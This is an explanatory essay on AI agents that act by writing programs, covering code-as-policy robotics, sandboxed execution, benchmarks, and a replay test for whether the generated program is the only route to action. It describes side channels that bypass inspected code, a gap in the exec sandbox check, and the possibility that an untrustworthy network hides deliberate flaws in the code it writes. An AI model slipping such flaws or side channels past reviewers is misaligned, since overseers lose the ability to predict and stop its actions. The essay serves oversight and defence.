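# Generated Code as the Only Route from an AI Agent to Its Actions

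## How an agent acts by writing programs

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes actions as well as answering questions. In most current agents, the model is a language model, a neural network that receives a text, called the prompt, and continues it. Because the model only produces text, other software has to turn its output into actions. In one kind of agent, the output is a computer program, and the agent acts by running it. These agents move robot arms, play video games and operate computers.

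The model receives a prompt containing a person's instruction and a description of what the program may use. It then writes a *generated program*, usually in Python. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that follows the fixed rules of the programming language, runs the program. The program acts on an *environment*, such as a kitchen, simulator, game or file system, by calling *primitives*. These are ready-made functions, such as "locate object" or "move gripper", that engineers usually supply. The environment returns results as sensor readings, printed text or error messages. The program uses some of these results while it runs, and in many systems the model receives them afterwards.

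The program is therefore a thin layer over many other components. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, describes action code as an interface to perception software, motion planners and controllers, not a replacement for them. In one example, a robot reaches for an object outside its workspace, but the program reports no error.

A program that produces an action cannot misstate it in the way a separate explanation can, because the program causes the action. An explanation can be false without changing what the agent does. But the program may be hard to understand, and then an overseer cannot predict the action even with access to the program.

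### A program of two lines

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, set out the method for robots while working at Google. In robotics a policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, write one step of an agent with such a policy as

$$O_{t+1} = \mathrm{Env}(\pi(O_t, G), O_t)$$

Here $O_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, $G$ is its goal, and $\pi$ is the policy, which maps the observation and goal to an action. The environment, Env, takes that action and returns the next observation. In a *trained policy*, $\pi$ is a neural network whose behaviour is determined by learned numerical weights, while in *code-as-policy* it is a generated program.

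One of the instructions Liang and colleagues use is "move rightwards until you see the apple". The model answered it with this:

```python
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

The interpreter begins with the call to `detect_object` in the first line. This primitive runs an object detector, a neural network that searches the camera image for a thing named in words, and returns true or false. The word `not` reverses that answer, and `while` makes the interpreter repeat the indented second line as long as the reversed answer is true, calling `detect_object` again after each pass. The second line sets the speed to zero along two axes and 0.1 along the third, which on this robot means to the right. The robot therefore keeps moving right until the detector finds the object, and then the program ends.

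After writing the two lines, the language model produces nothing more, whether the loop runs four times or four thousand.

Even a two-line program needs careful reading. Neither line sets the speed back to zero, so whether the robot stops when it finds the apple depends on how `set_velocity` works. The function may move the robot for a moment and then stop, or it may hold the last speed until another command arrives. The loop also has no time limit, so it never finishes in a room without an apple. And the program tests for "see" by checking whether the detector returns true, so a red ball could end the search if the detector mistook it for an apple. A reader can find these questions in the code but can answer them only by looking at the primitives.

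The generated code also specifies details that the instruction left open. When the next instruction was to do the same "faster, to the left, and with a banana", the model doubled the speed for "faster" and added a minus sign for "left", giving −0.2. An overseer who thinks 0.2 is too fast for a crowded room can object to that number before anything moves.

In the same series of instructions, the model also explained an action separately from the code that performed it. Asked why it had stopped, the model wrote a call to another primitive, `robot.say`, with a sentence about having seen a banana. The sentence fits the loop, which could end normally only when the detector reported a banana. But the robot would have spoken any sentence the model put in that call, whereas different code in the loop would have made the robot move differently.

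### Where the program comes from

The model can call `detect_object` because the prompt shows that the function exists. Liang and colleagues build their prompts from *hints*, which list the available functions in the style of Python's import statements, and *examples*, which pair an instruction with the code that carries it out. Each instruction is written as a comment, a line that the interpreter ignores. The new instruction goes at the end as one more comment, and the model continues the text with code.

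For the apple task, the prompt's example was an instruction to move backwards on seeing an orange. *Robots That Write Their Own Code* (Liang and Zeng, 2022), an account of the work for general readers, shows the code for both. The apple code uses the same two functions as the orange code, but in a loop instead of a single `if` test. Nobody had trained the model on the robot or collected demonstrations of the task.

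Most of the experiments used Codex, a model OpenAI had trained to write code, set to always pick the most likely next piece of text. The system can also keep earlier instructions and programs in the prompt, so that the model can interpret an instruction like "undo the last action". Bugs in the prompt's examples led to bugs in the output, and results were unreliable when a variable name stood for one type of object in one example and another type elsewhere. An overseer can use the prompt to guess what sort of program the model will write, but the interpreter runs the finished program the same way however it was produced.

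Programs may also call functions that nobody has written yet. In one tabletop example the robot has to move every block with an area above 0.2 that lies left of a red bowl. The code for picking out those blocks calls a function, `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th`, that has a name and no content. The system deals with this in steps:

1. It parses the code into a syntax tree, a representation of its grammatical structure, and looks for calls to functions that do not exist.
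2. For each missing function it sends the model a second prompt, specialised in writing definitions, and adds the result to the functions available.
3. It examines the new definition in the same way, and follows each branch to the bottom before it takes up the next.

Here the new definition called another missing function, `get_obj_bbox_area`, so the model wrote that too. This function gets an object's corner coordinates from an existing primitive and multiplies width by height. The prompt did not specify the order of these coordinates, but the model correctly inferred it from "xyxy" in the primitive's name. If the inference had been wrong, the program would have calculated the wrong areas without raising an error.

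On a benchmark of 37 robot-themed programming problems, the larger Codex model passed 95% when it wrote functions in layers and 81% when it had to write each solution in one piece. With layered code, an overseer has to collect and inspect the whole tree of functions, and the top-level program may be the least informative part of it.

### Running it

Before a program runs, the system checks its text and rejects import statements, special variables whose names begin with two underscores, and calls to `exec` or `eval`. An import could bring in a library that deletes files or opens network connections. The special variables give access to Python's internals. `exec` and `eval` run a string as code, so a program could assemble and run code that no reader had seen.

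The system then runs the checked program with `exec`, passing it two tables of names. The first, the globals, contains every function that the program may call. The second, the locals, starts empty and fills with the variables and functions that the program creates. If the program is supposed to return a value, the system reads it from the locals at the end. A call to a function that appears in neither table stops the program with an error. This is meant to limit the program to what the listed functions do.

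The list has a gap, however. According to Python's documentation for `exec`, as quoted in an entry on the language's bug tracker, the interpreter inserts the standard set of built-in functions if the table of globals has no entry for them. One of those functions is `open`, which reads and writes files, and the check that Liang and colleagues describe does not look for it. Whoever calls `exec` can close the gap by supplying a restricted set of built-ins. The omission hardly matters for a robot arm sorting toy blocks, but it is a serious problem for anyone who copies the design and treats the list as complete.

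Liang and Zeng warned that, even with the check, generated programs may cause unintended behaviour in physical hardware unless a person reviews them each time. In their view, limiting the primitives reduces the risk, but new combinations of familiar primitives still need work before anyone can call them equally safe.

### The evidence from 2022

Liang and colleagues compared their method with two others on a simulated table with ten coloured blocks and ten coloured bowls. One rival was a planner, a language model that answered in ordinary language instead of code. The other was CLIPort, a trained policy that had learned from 30,000 demonstrations. The hardest condition used instructions, colours and positions that had appeared neither in the prompts nor in CLIPort's training. For tasks with several steps, which the paper calls long-horizon, the success rates over 50 trials per task were these:

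| Task | Code | Language planner | CLIPort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put all blocks in different corners | 98% | 60% | 0% |
| Put blocks in bowls of a different colour | 60% | 92% | 0% |
| Stack all blocks at a given side or corner | 82% | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 80% | 64% | 0% |

The averages that the paper emphasizes come from three tasks, and the planner won one of them by a wide margin. CLIPort's failure is the clearer result. It had reached 79% on long-horizon tasks with familiar instructions and objects, against 97% for code, so it lacked the ability to apply its training to new cases. On tasks that needed exact positions, such as placing blocks along a diagonal line, the planner could not compete at all, while code succeeded in 62% of trials in the hardest condition.

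These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They come from a 2022 model that relied on a pick-and-place primitive for the physical work, and they measure whether the robot finished the task. The paper also claims that the policies are interpretable because they are code, and that people can therefore modify and reuse them easily. This claim matters more for oversight, but Liang and colleagues did not test it on readers. No experiment gave people a program and asked them to predict the robot's behaviour or spot a dangerous line. The paper also lists as a limitation that the researchers cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct. The policies are therefore interpretable in a weaker sense than the word first suggests, since a person may follow every line of a program and still not know whether the detector will find the bowl.

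### One program or many

The apple program is complete before the robot moves. Many later agents instead write a program, run it, look at the results and write another. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test of code-writing models on robot manipulation, calls each cycle a *turn*. In a turn, the agent receives observations and writes a Python program, which the environment runs to the end. A single-turn agent gets one turn, and a multi-turn agent gets several. The environment does not reset between turns, so a cup that the first program knocked over is still on its side when the second one starts.

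Fu and colleagues tested twelve models, none newer than 2025. Seven experienced robot programmers, who could debug as much as they wanted, wrote scripts that succeeded in 88.5% of runs on average. No model matched them in a single turn with only basic primitives. Over further turns, when the models received each program's printed output and error messages, most succeeded more often, partly because they could insert print commands to find out what the perception software had returned. Adding raw camera images to this text made results worse, but adding a separate model's written description of what had changed between two images improved them.

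Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, compared the two arrangements more directly, with newer models. A programming agent first wrote a set of robot tools, each of which carried out a complete motion, such as picking up a block and placing it elsewhere. In one condition, a model wrote a single program using these tools, which then ran without further input from the model. In the other, the model picked one tool at a time and saw the outcome before picking the next. Across five simulated tasks and two models, the program written in advance succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes (24%) and the step-by-step choice in 28 of 50 (56%). Half of the difference comes from one task, swapping blocks, where the program succeeded in 1 of 10 episodes and the step-by-step choice in 9 of 10. The sample is small, but the direction is plausible because a model that sees the outcome of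 each motion has to handle only the slips that occur, rather than plan for every slip that might.

When an agent writes a single program, an overseer can read all of it before the agent acts. When the agent works over many turns, the overseer can still read each program before it runs, but the later programs have not been written yet, and their contents will depend on how the model interprets the results of earlier ones. Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and CodeAct, which carries out tasks on computers, both work over many turns.

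If each turn shrinks to a single call, the agent comes close to *direct control*, in which the model chooses each action itself after each observation, with no program in between. Agents often choose direct control when they have the option. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on simulated robot tasks, which they could attempt by direct control, by writing programs or by training a policy. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of 456 hard tasks under conditions close to those of a real robot, with only sensor readings and, in most tasks, no second attempt. Under those conditions the agents mostly controlled the robot directly. They turned to programs when they could see the full state of the simulator and reset it freely, or when the world kept moving while they were reasoning. An agent that can write programs may therefore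 still act without them, so a developer who wants every action to pass through a program has to build the system to require it.

### Causal completeness and the oversight surface

A system has *causal completeness* if, given the program, its dependencies and the environment, the model has no further influence on behaviour while the program runs. A *dependency* is anything outside the program's text that affects what the program does, such as a library, a neural network or a setting. The apple loop is causally complete if its two primitives do only what their names suggest. One could then disconnect the language model as soon as it had written the second line without changing how the robot moves.

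Other programs in the same paper do not meet it. One moves the leftmost block to the right for as long as that block is the red one. To find the leftmost block, it calls the function `parse_obj` with the phrase "the left most block", which prompts the language model. On every pass through the loop, the model writes new code, which the system runs to get the name of a block. An overseer who approved the outer program would have done so without seeing this inner code. The inner code is therefore a *side channel*, an influence on behaviour that bypasses the program the overseer inspected. The system can easily close this one by waiting until the model has written the inner code, showing both texts to the overseer, and reusing the approved inner code on each pass.

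The *oversight surface* is the part of a system that an overseer can inspect to predict, permit or stop its actions. For the apple loop, this includes the two lines and the source code of `set_velocity`. The object detector's behaviour depends on its weights, so an overseer can test it on many pictures of apples but cannot read it like code. Causal completeness does not guarantee a large oversight surface. For example, if a one-line program hands the whole task to a trained policy, the language model has no further influence and the overseer can read only that line.

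## Deciding whether an agent should act through programs

A robot can clear a table without a generated program, through direct control or a trained policy. Whether a developer should require programs depends on what an overseer can see with each method and how much speed and success the developer gives up by using programs.

Under direct control, the overseer sees each action with its actual values, such as which cup the robot will grasp, at what height and with how much force. They can veto that action but can't see the next one, because the model chooses it only after seeing the result. A generated program shows the whole plan, including what the robot will do if a grasp fails, but uses placeholders for some values. It might refer to "the nearest cup", and nobody knows which cup that is until the detector runs. A trained policy has no comparable text to inspect. An overseer can run it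 many times in a test kitchen and count the breakages, but the results may not hold in a real kitchen that differs from the test one.

Under direct control, the robot must wait for a large model to respond before every movement or short batch of movements. Programs and trained policies react without that wait. But a trained policy needs data, hardware and time before it can do anything, and it may not cope with new tasks. The one Liang and colleagues tested in 2022 solved none of the unfamiliar multi-step tasks. Writing a program in advance requires anticipating what will happen, which is probably why programs did worse than step-by-step choices in the small comparison by Ge and colleagues.

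### Python against JSON

For tasks on a computer, the evidence favours programs more clearly. Agents commonly acted by writing a tool call in JSON, a text format of named fields and values, or as a line of text with a fixed layout. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, a framework in which models write Python instead, and compared the three formats on 17 models.

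In the paper's first experiment, each task needed only a single call to a single tool, so loops and variables could not help. Python still gave the best results for 8 of the 17 models, probably because models are trained on much more ordinary code than on any particular tool-calling format.

The second experiment used 82 new tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning. Most needed several tools, and the agent had at most ten turns. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed an average of 5.5 turns with Python and 7.7 with text. The paper's headline figures, up to 20 percentage points more success and up to 30% fewer actions, describe best cases like this one. Weaker models gained little, and some did worse. Claude Instant solved 31.7% with JSON and 20.7% with Python, and the strongest model with openly available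 weights also did slightly better with JSON.

All of these models are long out of date, but the main reason for the gain still holds. Python lets a model store a result, pass it to another tool and repeat the sequence for every item in a list, all in one action. With JSON, the model has to write each of those calls separately.

Having an agent act through programs changes what an overseer reads. Suppose an agent has to refund forty customers whom a shop charged twice. The overseer would read either forty JSON calls, each with a name and an amount, or one Python loop that refunds everyone on a list. A mistake in the rule, such as refunding both charges instead of one, is easy to spot in the loop and tedious to find in forty calls. But the loop doesn't show mistakes in the data, such as a test account with an absurd balance, which would stand out among the JSON calls. An overseer who relies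 on reading programs therefore still needs a check on the individual calls as the program makes them.

### Code-based tool use in products

Companies adopted the idea in 2025, mainly to save money. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic launched in November 2024. Usually, the software around the model first loads a description of every available tool into the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. When the model writes a call, the software pauses the model, makes the call, and adds the result to the context before the model continues.

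In September 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published an alternative, Varda and Pai's *Code Mode*. It converts the tools into a programming interface in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and gives the model a single tool that runs code. The code runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment. It has no general internet access and can reach the outside world only through the converted tools. Every call goes first to a supervising program, which holds the passwords and adds them, so the generated code never contains them.

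Anthropic described much the same method that autumn. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, the example is a request to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once when it arrives and once when the model copies it into the next call. For a two-hour meeting, that can add 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, a commentary on the article, considers this problem subtler than the familiar one of too many tool descriptions, and equally interesting. A program avoids it. In Python it would look roughly like this:

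```python
transcript = drive.get_document("sales meeting")
salesforce.attach(lead, transcript)
```

The transcript goes from one service to the other as a variable. The model sees none of it unless the program prints it.

This also helps oversight. If the transcript contains a sentence written to manipulate AI models, it cannot affect the model while the program runs, because the model never receives it. The overseer who approved the two lines knows where the transcript will go, whatever it contains. The arrangement also protects private data. Anthropic describes software that replaces email addresses with placeholders before any output reaches the model, and restores the real addresses when a later call needs them.

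But the same gap removes a safeguard. A model that reads the transcript might notice that it comes from the wrong meeting, while these two lines would attach it anyway. The conversation log also no longer contains a copy of the transferred data, so an overseer who wants a record has to keep it elsewhere. In Cloudflare's design, the supervising program is the natural place for that record because every call passes through it. That program could also stop an unreasonable refund that looked harmless when written as a line in a loop.

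Anthropic's figure of 150,000 tokens reduced to 2,000 describes only one case, in which an agent loads just the tool descriptions it needs. Sezer (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, measured a smaller reduction in a test for an industry-analysis site. Code used 78.5% fewer input tokens than direct tool calls but took 7% longer, and both methods succeeded every time. Anthropic warns that running generated code requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

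Cloudflare has since extended the method to its entire programming interface, according to Carey's *Code Mode*, which describes the generated code as "a compact plan". By March 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), the company had turned the method on by default in its portals, which combine many services behind one address. A developer can therefore have an agent that acts through programs without having chosen that design for oversight, and perhaps without anyone reading the programs.

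Reading an agent's programs also takes some knowledge of the environment they run in. *Building an Agent That Leverages Throwaway Code*, a developer's account from 2025, includes the log of an agent that had to find a computer's network address and draw a picture of it. The first program opened what looked like an ordinary file, `current-ip`, but opening it caused software outside the sandbox to make a web request. The second program crashed because a drawing library needed a web page that did not exist, and the third succeeded with a different library.

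### The Embodied First Exam

Robots make the choice harder because the world can change while the model is reasoning. The broadest evidence on how agents handle this comes from the Embodied First Exam, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026. The full exam contains 1,156 tasks on 47 robots, including arms, humanoids and drones. Nine of its 35 task collections are new, and the others adapt existing robotics tests. A separate program, which the agent cannot change, decides whether each attempt succeeded.

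A task can come in up to three settings with the same starting scene and the same rule for success:

- In the *Standard* setting, with sensor readings only and usually no second attempt, the simulation pauses while the agent reasons.
- The *Realtime* setting is the same, except that the simulation keeps running.
- In the *Privileged* setting, with full access to the simulator and unlimited resets, the agent submits a finished motion or, in some tasks, a program.

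The eight agents attempted only the core set of hard tasks, once per setting. These are the success rates of the four best:

| Agent's model | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Realtime (54 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |

The other four solved between 2.4% and 6.4% of the Standard tests. The columns cover different numbers of tasks, but the gap remains on the 391 tasks that have both versions, where GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the Standard tests and 77% of the Privileged ones. In separate runs on those tasks, the researchers gave it parts of the privileged access. Its success rose from 28% to 45% with access to exact object positions, to 53% with the ability to reset, and to 68% with both. Resets helped more than exact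 positions, largely because the agent could save the scene before a difficult step and retry from there.

A separate coding agent read the logs of 1,489 randomly sampled attempts and labelled how the agent acted in each one. In the Standard setting, 61% of attempts used direct control, while 82% in the Privileged setting and 97% in the Realtime setting used programs. Only six attempts trained a policy, though few tasks came with the equipment to train one.

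The same model switches methods when the conditions change. In a bottle-handover task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a script when it had access to the simulator. With only cameras, it sent one command at a time and checked the images after each. In a badminton match, it used a program to track the shuttlecock and swing the racket, used the logs to revise the program at each pause, and won 11–4.

These percentages measure how often each method was chosen, so they do not show that direct control works better than code in the Standard setting. But they suggest that a developer who requires programs loses the least in fast tasks, where direct control is barely an option.

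Direct control also varies in how often the model checks its surroundings. In one Standard task, Claude Opus 5.5 was using a robot to carry sheets of plywood. It drove the robot backwards and sideways with a single command, without checking the cameras on the way, and the robot hit a curb and tipped over. At the other extreme, two agents guided a metal loop along a bent wire with a physical robot arm, using only commands such as "up", "left" or "rotate". An overseer could understand each command without knowing the path the loop would take.

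The Privileged figure also needs a qualification, because in most of those tests the agent used a program to work out a motion and then submitted only the motion, as a long table of numbers. For one group of two-armed tasks, each row has 34 columns and covers four milliseconds, so a minute of movement takes about half a million numbers. An overseer can predict the motion completely by replaying the table in a simulator, but the table is almost impossible to read. To find out why the arm swings left, they need the program that produced the table.

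### The soccer match

One task in the exam gave agents a real opportunity to train a policy. Each agent controlled two humanoid robots, joint by joint, in a soccer match against a team with a trained policy. Agents had four hours for the task. One version provided a graphics processor (GPU), a library for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), copies of the match to train on, and instructions with an example. The other provided none of these, although agents could still write learning code with ordinary numerical libraries.

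| Setting | Equipment | Attempts | Trained a policy | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPU | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Standard | No GPU | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Realtime | GPU | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Realtime | No GPU | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Privileged | GPU | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Privileged | No GPU | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Without access to the simulator, only teams with trained policies won. Five teams won with access, and all five reused the opponent's walking network, which came with the simulator. So every winning team in the table walked with a neural network, whether or not the agent had trained it.

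GPT-6 Astra played one Standard match with the GPU and one without it. With the GPU, it trained policies for walking and ball control, combined them with tactics that it wrote as code, and won 10–8. Without the GPU, it wrote the walking motion as code too and tuned the motion's parameters with automatic search. Its robots fell 59 times and lost 3–13.

Wang and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison. The two versions differ in the processor, the library, the practice matches and the instructions, so one task is not enough to tell which difference mattered. The teams that relied on code also had less computing power to improve it. Even with the GPU, only 4 of the 20 attempts without simulator access won.

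Still, the result agrees with what robotics engineers expect. In *RLE-BENCH*, another test of coding agents on robotics work, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that direct control does not scale to dexterous handling or fast locomotion, and that engineers must then use a learned policy or controller. They use this assumption to justify their choice of tasks and do not test it.

### Replacing the network with a readable program

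Some AI safety researchers have proposed a much more ambitious use of generated programs. A person can accept a mathematical proof without trusting whoever found it, because the proof can be checked line by line. But to accept a chess move, a person has to either play well enough to judge it or trust the player. Much of what people want from advanced AI is hard to judge in the same way, and nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and confirm that it deserves trust.

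The proposal is to have the network write a program that does the job, then to check the program and use it in place of the network. Instead of asking a model for medical advice, a hospital would ask it to write a transparent advice system. Testing the model can never cover every question a patient might ask, but if the program is simple enough, an analyst might be able to show that no input leads it to recommend a worthless treatment.

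Supporters argue that finding a readable program for a task should be easier than interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside an existing network. A complete explanation of a network would amount to a readable program for the same task, so finding some readable program is no harder than explaining the network completely. It may be much easier, because the program can have a different structure from the network. A chess program, for example, can use an ordinary search algorithm that examines possible moves and replies. However, the argument only compares the two problems, and both might be too hard.

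The main objection is that capable behaviour is too messy to express in readable code. Brains and neural networks, the only systems that show broad intelligence, consist of huge numbers of small adjustments that proved useful. Earlier hand-written expert systems kept failing on cases their designers had not foreseen. A strong chess player may value some odd feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to win. People could read thousands of such preferences written as code and still not understand them.

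Defenders of the proposal reply that expert systems failed mainly because they took so much labour, which language models greatly reduce. They also concede that a program may contain opaque parts, but argue that it can still be a large improvement. For example, a chess program with a readable search and a small network that scores positions is easier to oversee than one large network that chooses moves. Rules that work "on average" are also acceptable if a reader can tell what each rule does and that it does nothing dangerous.

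Another objection is that an untrustworthy network might hide a flaw in the program it writes, and reviewers might miss it. Checking the program removes the need to trust the network only to the extent that the check would catch deliberate flaws, which are harder to catch than accidental ones.

The soccer match supports the objection about messiness, at least for walking. No agent that had to write a walking motion as code won, even with automatic tuning. The badminton win suggests that speed alone is not the obstacle, though it is only one match. But the soccer match also supports the second reply. GPT-6 Astra's winning team kept its tactics in code, so an overseer could read the rules that sent a robot towards the ball, even though learned weights controlled the robot's legs.

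For a robot that works near people, the best starting point seems to be to write decisions in code and use trained networks for the movements that code handles badly. The two will not always be cleanly separated. In a test of visual position tracking by Ma and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra added a small neural network as a fallback for when the depth readings were unreliable. An overseer would have to know when the program switches to that network.

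### Where code has won

Games with clear rules give the proposal its best support. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) starts from a chess competition between AI models, in which 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, came from illegal moves. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had the same model write its own *harness*, the code that connects a model to its task. Their system keeps many versions of the code and picks one to improve, balancing promising versions against less explored ones. It runs the chosen version in the game and sends errors back to the model, which rewrites the code.

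In one arrangement, the model still chooses each move, but code checks whether the move is legal and makes the model try again if it is not. With the finished checks, every move was legal in all 145 text games tested. This is a useful compromise when a developer needs the model's judgement, because the model chooses the actions and people can read the code that checks them. The code enforces only the rules of the game, so an overseer would have to add any other limits.

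In a second arrangement, the code chooses the moves and no model runs during play. The system scored each version of the code as

$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it made an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward at the end of the game, between 0 and 1. A program that always plays legally and earns nothing scores 0.5, so the search first favours legal play and then good play. It took about 89 rounds of rewriting on average.

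The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870 on 16 one-player games, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the code. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without high reasoning cost about $640.

The average makes the programs look slightly better than they were. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning won five of the games, the programs won three, and they tied in eight, so the two were close in quality. Both sides of the comparison are also dated, because newer models play better and presumably write better programs. The result still shows that a small model can write code that matches a much stronger model's play, and that neither model is needed once the code is written. The code uses only basic Python functions and standard libraries, so it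 also meets the test of causal completeness.

The choice of games limits the conclusion. They include puzzles such as 2048 and the sliding fifteen puzzle, which have exact rules and a score that a computer can calculate. Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this part because a program would have to reason about its opponent, often by searching through possible continuations during play. They also measured reward and cost but did not test whether a person could follow the code after dozens of automatic rewrites.

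A data centre's scheduler decides which computer runs which job, and a poor one wastes expensive machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to alter programs inside an evolutionary search. It reportedly produced a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that engineers preferred partly because they could read it.

Research on other schedulers gives a practical reason for such a preference. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) reports that simple rules sometimes beat a neural scheduler on particular cases, and that engineers had no easy way to adjust the network for those cases. An engineer can fix a written rule by changing the line that causes the problem.

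An opaque scheduler can also be converted into a readable one. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) trains a neural scheduler, records its decisions, and fits a decision tree to the record. A decision tree is a chart of simple questions that ends in an action. Training the network first is worthwhile because earlier attempts to train trees directly struggled even to balance a pole on a cart, while trees converted from networks can handle harder problems.

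The tree will sometimes disagree with the network it copies. If engineers let the network make the decisions and used the tree to explain them, each disagreement would mislead the engineers about what the scheduler was going to do. Letting the tree make the decisions may waste some computing time when the two disagree, but engineers can still see what the scheduler will do by reading the tree.

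## Checking that the program is the only route to action

An overseer can learn what an agent will do by reading its program only if nothing else steers the agent while the program runs. This property, called causal completeness, can be defined exactly, and a developer can test for it.

### The exact condition

Let $C$ be the program's text, $L$ its dependencies and $E$ the environment, including chance events such as sensor noise and random numbers. A system is causally complete if its behaviour $B$ while the program runs is

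$$B = \mathrm{Run}(C, L, E)$$

Run stands for the interpreter's fixed rules. Let $M$ be the model's internal state, meaning its weights and everything it has computed with them. Because $M$ does not appear in the equation,

$$P(B \mid C, L, E, M) = P(B \mid C, L, E)$$

If the program is the only route to action, someone who knows the program, its dependencies and the environment could not predict the behaviour any better by also looking inside the model.

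The same condition can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An arrow runs from $M$ to $C$ because the model writes the program, and arrows run from $C$, $L$ and $E$ to $B$. There is also an arrow from $E$ to $M$, because the model usually sees the scene before it writes. No arrow runs directly from $M$ to $B$, and none runs from $M$ to $L$ or $E$ once the program has started. The model may have changed a setting or moved a cup in a previous turn without violating the condition, as long as the overseer inspects the setting and the cup as they are now.

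Even if the program is the only route to action, the model's state and the behaviour will be correlated, since a model that has seen an apple is more likely to write a program about apples. Correlation therefore cannot show whether there is another route. To test for one, someone can switch the model off, or replace it with another model, after it has finished writing the program. If there is no other route, the behaviour should stay the same.

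$E$ must exclude anything the model computes during the run. Suppose a program sends questions to a web address and the model answers them. A developer who counted that address as part of the environment could make the equation true of any system.

### Replaying a saved program

The test follows from the intervention:

1. Save the program, its dependencies, the starting state of the environment and a log of the actions.
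2. Restore the starting state and disconnect the model, so that any attempt to reach it causes an error.
3. Run the saved program and compare its actions with the log.
4. Change one line, write down what the rules of the language predict, and run the program again.

The last step catches programs that run without affecting anything. Liang and colleagues give an example that suits it, in which a robot moves a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while the block is to the left of a blue bowl. Slightly rearranged, the program is:

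```python
step = 0.05
block, bowl = get_pos("red block"), get_pos("blue bowl")
while block[0] < bowl[0]:
    put_first_on_second("red block", block + [step, 0])
    block = get_pos("red block")
```

If the block starts 32 cm to the left of the bowl and the robot places it exactly, the robot makes seven moves and the block ends up 3 cm past the bowl's position. If 0.05 is changed to 0.10, the robot should make four moves and overshoot by 8 cm. If it still makes seven, something other than the first line controls the size of the steps.

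*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a test framework for agents in finance and lists what a replay must hold fixed, including the tool definitions, the stopping rule, the state of the environment, the model and its prompt. A replay of a saved program does not need the model or its prompt, because it does not call the model.

The program needs to be saved because the model may write a different one if asked again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output of models running on a provider's servers varies even when they are set to pick the most likely text every time. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many requests arrive together.

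Software for recording and replaying agents already exists. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every unpredictable input to a run, such as a model's reply or a tool's result. It can then take some of these inputs from the record and run the rest live with new code. In a test on six recorded failures, with simulated model replies, a full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions and made no calls to the model. Tests built from the recordings failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code in all six cases.

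A full replay plays back the model's recorded replies instead of calling the model. If a program had asked the model a question partway through its run, the replay would supply the recorded answer and still match the log. A developer testing for causal completeness therefore has to set up the replay tool so that such a request fails.

Recorded sensor readings also cause a problem after an edit, because the old camera readings no longer describe the table once the block moves 10 cm instead of 5. *Replayable Financial Agents* makes the same point about tools in general: a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent starts making different calls. The developer therefore has to run the edited program in a simulator, or on the real robot with everything back in its starting place. Real robots never repeat a movement exactly, so the developer should do several runs with the model connected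 and several without it, and compare the spread of the results.

A matching replay also checks only the lines that ran. If a program calls the model only when the detector fails to find the block, a replay in which the detector succeeds would never reach that call. The developer can set up scenes that trigger each branch, but it is safer to run every program, in normal use as well, in a process that cannot reach the model, so that any hidden request causes an error.

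### When a neural network carries out the instructions

In some agents, one network writes an instruction in ordinary language and a second network carries it out. This resembles writing a program, except that no fixed rules connect the words to the actions.

*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) first trained a network to judge whether an image fits a description. To learn a new concept from four example images, the system proposed ten descriptions, kept the one the network judged to fit the examples best, and used it to classify a fifth image. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although its descriptions rarely matched the true ones. Some concepts have several valid descriptions, and sometimes a partial one was enough. Someone who read the description would often have misunderstood what the system was looking for.

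The researchers also tested text-editing rules, which they could write either in English or as regular expressions, a formal notation for patterns in text. A network that carried out the regular expressions the system had inferred got 76% of the validation cases right, while ordinary software that follows the notation's exact rules got 90%. The researchers concluded that there is no reason to avoid an exact interpreter like this when one is available. But nobody can write one by hand for concepts such as "a small dog".

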